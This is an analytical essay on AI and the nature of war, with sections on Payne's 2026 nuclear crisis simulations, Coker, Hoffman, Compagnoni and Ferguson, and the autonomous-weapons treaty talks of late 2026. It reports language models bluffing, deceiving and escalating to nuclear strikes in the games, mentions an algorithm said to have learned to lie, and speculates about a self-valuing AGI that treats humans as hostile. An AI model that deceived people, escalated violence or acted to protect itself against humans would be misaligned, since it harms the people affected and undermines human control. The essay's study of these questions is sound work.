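The games' most interesting evidence about war's nature is that some familiar features of war persisted when AI models made the decisions. The models bluffed, built reputations and misread each other. Much of what Payne called the psychology of strategy therefore appeared in systems that had never evolved or had a body. Friction persisted too, at least where Payne programmed it in. GPT-5.2 described one nuclear attack as "strictly limited" to military targets on the same turn that an accident turned it into all-out war.

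The answer depends on why human psychology would belong to war's nature. If it belongs there because it shapes how states behave, machine strategists may change war only by degree, perhaps by making leaders readier to use nuclear weapons. If it belongs there because war requires someone to feel fear, a war run by models would lack part of that nature, even if the moves looked familiar. The experiment can help assess the first possibility but not the second.

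### Can machines exercise judgment?

Many scholars think command requires a kind of judgment AI doesn't have. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes prediction easier, which makes human judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean deciding what matters. A model might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a convoy is carrying missiles, but a government would still have to decide whether to bomb it during peace talks.

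In 2023, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen went further, arguing that commanders have to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence that fits several, whereas machine learning generalizes from past data. They think more data and computing power won't give machines the kind of reasoning that command requires. James Johnson also stresses the role of perception and emotion in command, and adds that restricting AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its effects on strategy.

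In 2021 Payne would have agreed with much of this. His 2026 results give him a reply to Hunter and Bowen. Nobody had trained the models for his game, yet within a few moves they inferred what sort of opponent they faced, often correctly. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. But near the end of one game that it was winning, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost to a strategic nuclear threat. Human leaders have made the same mistake, so this hardly proves that machines can't interpret an enemy. A harder problem, which Payne admits, is knowing whether the reasons the models wrote down produced their choices.

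Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is stronger, because better prediction cannot determine what a state ought to want. In Payne's games, too, a human wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as winning. But the division between prediction and judgment is hard to maintain in practice. According to an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the two will blur as people and machines pass work back and forth. When a system picks three options out of thirty for a general to consider, for example, the selection already involves a judgment about what matters.

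Time pressure makes this worse. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that machine-speed systems will probably cancel out any modest advantages people have as decision-makers. Overloaded officers will bundle decisions to clear the backlog. They can remain formally responsible for judgments they have no time to make.

People may also judge differently because they know that machines are involved. Payne recalled a RAND war game in which human players made all the decisions but imagined that both sides had autonomous systems. They escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines.

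### The forecasts in 2026

Both men expected AI to develop slowly. In November 2018, Hoffman thought autonomy beyond narrow tasks was "at least a decade or two away". The same year, Payne described AI as "narrow and brittle", good at its speciality but bad at switching to anything else. In 2021 he thought artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of thinking, was still "a very long way" off.

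They were too cautious about how broad AI's abilities would become. Little more than seven years after Hoffman's talk, general-purpose language models were bargaining, bluffing and forecasting in seven kinds of simulated nuclear crisis. Armed forces have also adopted AI quickly. Hoffman wrote in February 2026 that AI was already producing results in wartime, especially in intelligence and targeting. According to the foreword to a monograph by Pfaff (2026), published that August, AI is rapidly becoming central to how American forces "sense, understand, decide, and act", and systems that recommend courses of action are expected to take a larger role.

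They were more accurate about the order of events. AI was used in targeting and staff work before strategy, and as late as 2026, Payne wrote that nobody was proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. Hoffman's prediction that governments would not leave the decision to go to war to an algorithm has also held so far.

That is some support for Hoffman's view that people will stay in charge, but Payne's argument doesn't require machines to have the authority to start a war. A model can influence strategy by predicting what an enemy is likely to do and recommending responses for leaders to consider. The available evidence doesn't show how often leaders follow such advice on strategic questions, or whether they would have decided differently without it.

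## Does war remain a human activity under human control?

A government can keep the decision to go to war and still leave most of the fighting to machines. Christopher Coker, who spent most of his career at the London School of Economics and died in 2023, wanted to know how that would affect people.

### Coker and the "human thing"

Coker's article *Still 'the human thing'?* (2018) takes its title from the Greek historian Thucydides, who called war *to anthropon*, the human thing, and did not define it further. Coker reads this as a remark about experience, in that war brings out what people are like and changes them. Even the bravest soldiers can be traumatised by what they see and do. Soldiers can also usually understand their enemies, and sometimes pity them.

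The article began as a lecture named after Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations. Waltz's 1959 book *Man, the State and War* explained war through three "images": human nature, the state, and a system of states with no authority above them. Coker thinks Waltz's idea of human nature is outdated, since it dates from 1959, when people still believed that only humans could play chess or fly a plane. He also objects that Waltz thought people's fate depended mainly on other people rather than on their technology.

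Coker disagrees with Waltz and adopts the French sociologist Bruno Latour's view that agency includes whatever makes an act possible. Nobody can hammer in a nail without a hammer, so the hammer is part of the agency, though it intends nothing. Coker applies the same idea to animals. The German army mobilised 1.8 million horses in the First World War and 2.7 million in the Second. The horses greatly extended what soldiers could do, but they were not agents in the way soldiers are.

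On this view, an autonomous weapon extends human agency much as a horse did, and war stays human however many machines take part. This argument seems too simple, because a cavalryman chose whom to charge, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target. Latour's definition misses this difference because the horse and the weapon both make an attack possible.

Coker recognizes that AI may be a special case, and asks whether it should count as a "fourth image" beside Waltz's three. AI would qualify only if it helped explain why wars happen, which Coker never says it does. Making wars faster would not be enough. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned against mistaking competence for comprehension. A smart lift can work out the quickest and smoothest route between floors without understanding anything. A weapon could likewise be very good at finding tanks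 without understanding what a war is.

A machine with the authority to kill is dangerous even if it isn't clever. Coker suggests that the real danger may lie in handing more and more key decisions to machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves". His warning remains relevant because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

Coker concedes that human judgment in war is often terrible, since soldiers take revenge for dead friends, dehumanise their enemies and sometimes enjoy killing. He quotes a roboticist who calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". But he suspects that hoping for more ethical robots is wishful thinking, because a robot's ethics can only be as good as the programs people give it.

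The article ends strangely, with Coker imagining superintelligent machines that lose interest in fighting and go on strike, which might force people to live together on better terms. He then says that machines able to think for themselves are a long way off. In the meantime, he expects machines to stop being tools and become collaborators, and he is most depressed by the prospect that they will copy us. They may conclude that war is what humans do and help us wage it more effectively than ever. His evidence was a newspaper report about a Facebook algorithm that had learned to lie by observing its users. Payne's language models, which picked up some human attitudes to risk from human writing, are better evidence for his view.

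### How close Coker comes to Hoffman

In the late chapter *Thinking about the future of war*, Coker concludes that AI will again change war's character, "but it will be many years before it changes its nature". This is close to Hoffman's forecast for the next decade or two. But Coker's wording implies that war's nature will eventually change, and it doesn't limit that change to one of degree. Hoffman expects war's nature to shift sooner, but thinks politically directed violence will endure.

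They also disagree about what matters most in war. Coker (2023) says in *Debating the Future of War* that politics alone cannot explain war's appeal or resilience. War also has an "existential" side, which is what fighting means to the people who do it. He argues that no state or armed group could wage war unless those people were willing to die, as the war in Ukraine shows very clearly.

If two governments fought over an island using only robots, Hoffman's definition would count it as war, because there would be violence, each side would be trying to defeat the other, luck would play a part, and both governments would have political aims. But robots cannot sacrifice themselves in Coker's sense, so the fighting would lack something he considered essential to war.

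Hoffman draws on Coker for a narrower point about how readily governments use force. He quotes a warning from Coker's 2001 book *Humane Warfare* about leaders "intoxicated" by risk-free war. The example of drone pilots shows how the two men's concerns differ. According to Coker's 2018 article, the military monitors pilots' brain rhythms, heart rates and eye movements, and can transfer control of the aircraft if a pilot seems too stressed. In Hoffman's framework, this reduces friction by limiting the effects of fatigue and fear. Coker would also ask how being treated like a faulty part affects the pilot.

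Such fears can be exaggerated. Coker noted in the 2023 essay that people had expected drone pilots to lose their moral skills, and said they hadn't. He still thought the real danger from computers was that "we begin to think like them".

### Who directs the fight?

Hoffman also considers people part of war's nature, and said so in his West Point talk in November 2018. He did not anticipate battles without human combatants, and he said no one should expect governments to let an algorithm decide whether to go to war or accept battle. But his claim about human control was weaker than it had been a year earlier. In the 2017–18 article, he wrote that warriors might delegate decisions to machines "but they will be directing the fight". In the talk, he said "a human will be directing the fight at some level", which would be true even if the only human directing it were a general in a distant headquarters.

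At West Point he also asked whether a supervising "man on the loop" is "a nice ethical artifact that is fatal in future contests". He left this as a question, but it poses a problem for his own position. If waiting for a person gets ships sunk, navies will stop waiting, and the first to do so will put pressure on the rest. More senior commanders will then face the same pressure, and Hoffman doesn't explain why it should stop short of the decision to go to war.

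One possible reason is that speed rarely matters much in the decision to go to war. Governments usually take weeks or months to decide, so they gain little from a machine that decides in a second. A surprise attack is the exception, and Hoffman's article allows for it. Its table summarising the effects of autonomy lists defensive systems that respond at critical moments, "displacing human decisions to initiate warfare". If such a system can start a war, a government can lose control of that decision without choosing to give it up.

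Hoffman bases his confidence on a sentence that appears in both the article and the talk, which says that warfare will remain an instrument of policy as long as people are "responsible" for directing it, writing the code, and supplying and maintaining the machines. This is true, but largely by definition, because a war that people direct for political ends is an instrument of policy. The dispute is partly about whether people will keep directing it.

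His other two conditions don't help much. People design and bury landmines, but nobody controls a mine that kills a farmer ten years after the war ends, and the death serves nobody's policy. A government could also let AI write all its software and still decide what its wars were for.

The word "responsible" can also mean either that a person makes the decisions or that a person answers for them. A court might hold a captain responsible for an attack that the ship's software carried out while the crew could only watch. Hoffman's conclusion requires people to make the decisions, and the captain's liability doesn't show that anyone did.

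### Hoffman on autonomous weapons

In his 2018 review of Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, Hoffman gives people different amounts of control at different levels of war. Political leaders start wars and set their aims. Theatre commanders make the plans, with AI systems supporting their judgment. Below them, where a crew may be too slow to defend its own ship, machines become "the foot soldiers and the supporting staff".

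Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the law of war requires a person lower down as well. They say only a human can make the moral judgments behind the rules of distinction (telling fighters from civilians) and proportionality (weighing expected harm to civilians against the military gain). Hoffman reports the argument without saying whether he accepts it. He asks whether the standard should differ between offensive and defensive weapons, or between a system that destroys only unmanned machines and one that might kill a fighter in a crowded city, and whether there can be a line at all.

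Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on policy at the Pentagon, would rather set norms for human judgment in taking life than ban AI in unmanned weapons. Hoffman asks whether people should build machines that make moral decisions, even if they can. But he also thinks Scharre, in his caution, neglects the risk of falling behind a rival with "no qualms with winning at any cost". He highly recommends Scharre's book but wishes it had examined the opportunities as rigorously as the ethical concerns.

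These worries are reasonable, but the review does not specify which attacks a person must approve. Without that, Hoffman's claim that a human will direct the fight "at some level" is almost impossible to disprove.

### If people lose control

Two articles in Military Strategy Magazine reach opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about control. Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues that AI brings out war's human core, because people can concentrate on politics, psychology and ethics as machines take over the practical details. He draws on chess, where the program AlphaZero found new ways to use familiar principles and the best players improved by studying them. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with chess engines beat grandmasters who also had engines, which he attributes to how well the amateurs worked with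 the machines.

Alloui-Cros therefore expects AI to give strategists more options and leave the choice to them. He says war's nature does not change "as long as humans remain in control" and can refuse a machine's proposals. Hoffman relies on the same condition. Alloui-Cros is less convincing when he argues that AI weapons do only what people tell them to, so an enemy who works out their rules can easily predict them. This argument fits programs with fixed rules better than the language models in Payne's games, which sometimes misread each other badly.

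Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, drops the condition and imagines how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conscious and far more intelligent than people would affect Clausewitz's trinity. Chance would play a smaller part, because the machine would adjust to events at once and face almost no friction compared with humans. A human commander's genius would then matter little.

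A superintelligent machine that people controlled and that was *not* conscious would endanger policy most. Each side would know that the other's machine could attack relentlessly, so it would prepare its own to do the same. Programmers could build in political limits, but governments would have less influence once the fighting began. Compagnoni thinks passion is the element that might survive. A machine that valued itself highly enough might see any human activity as hostile and live in constant "AI-fear".

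Articles by Alloui-Cros and Compagnoni both refer to an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then kill the citizens listed as casualties. Alloui-Cros treats it as a warning that people who never see war's horrors have no reason to end it. Compagnoni uses the same idea to suggest that two AGI commanders might calculate the likely result of a battle and destroy their own forces accordingly. Clausewitz considered such a "war by algebra" and thought that passion made it impossible.

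Compagnoni's argument about chance is weak when both sides have an AGI. Each machine would have to predict an opponent as clever as itself that was trying to deceive it, so Murray's point about enemies who adapt in unexpected ways would apply again. The argument about policy is better, because it doesn't require a machine to be conscious and it resembles what Hoffman says about attacks too fast for humans to respond to.

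If a machine with no purpose of its own turned violent, Compagnoni would call the result "an unnatural disaster" rather than war. Even if many people died, the nature of war would not have changed, because nobody would be waging war.

### Fear, honour and interest

Human control may also be less reassuring than this debate assumes. Michael Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, takes the human motives of fear, honour and interest from Thucydides in *Ghost in the Machine* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). Athenian envoys cited these motives to justify their empire before an assembly in Sparta. Ferguson thinks the same motives will govern wars fought with machines, because machines have only the interests people give them. He agrees with Coker that war is still "the human thing".

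Ferguson sees this as bad news. In March 1945, 334 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Humans in a democracy made that decision. He therefore calls it "a puzzling leap of faith" to assume that keeping humans in the loop can make war ethical. Having a person in the loop means a court has someone to blame, but that person may be just as willing to burn a city.

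Ferguson expects unmanned weapons to make wars easier to start and harder to finish, partly for the reasons Hoffman gives about a detached public. He adds that an enemy who can't reach soldiers will look for other people to kill, such as the engineers and factory workers who make the weapons. In 2024, for example, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to assassinate Armin Papperger, the head of a German arms company that was supplying Ukraine.

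His comparison with the My Lai and Haditha massacres is weaker. American troops committed both after mines or bombs had killed their comrades and they couldn't find the enemy responsible. The cases suggest that a hidden enemy can provoke atrocities, but neither involved robots.

His main concern is the size of Western armies. The United States had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, nearly a million fewer than in 1989, and the British Army shrank from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950 after 2000. He thinks a war between equally advanced powers would still require large armies, because each side would learn to counter the other's machines. If he is right, the human experience of war that Coker describes will survive because people will still be dying in large numbers.

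Ferguson also argues that necessity pushes both sides to escalate beyond the control of the people involved or their machines. A war can therefore have entirely human motives without being under anyone's control.

### Rules on human control in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but governments disagree about whether it is enough. Ferguson notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That was an understanding between the two presidents, and Biden left office two months later.

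The main negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October 2026 members were considering a Peruvian ambassador's proposal for fifteen days of treaty negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold treats as evidence of broad support for international controls.

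The conference chose something weaker on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so they could not outvote the others.

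The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. During the conference it had called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase from the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days after the decision, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", as the ICRC's title for her speech puts it (ICRC, 2026).

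Even a binding rule would not guarantee human control. Governments may break it when they fear defeat, and Ferguson's history gives little reason to expect otherwise. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because the same drone could wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. And an army could technically comply by having an officer approve targets faster than anyone could examine them. Hoffman's crew, only nominally on the loop, would have similarly little control.

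Governments may keep control of these weapons even without a treaty, since few would want a weapon to start a war they hadn't chosen. The way armed forces use the systems would be better evidence of human control than whether a treaty exists. For example, it would help to know how long operators have to look at a target and how often they reject one.
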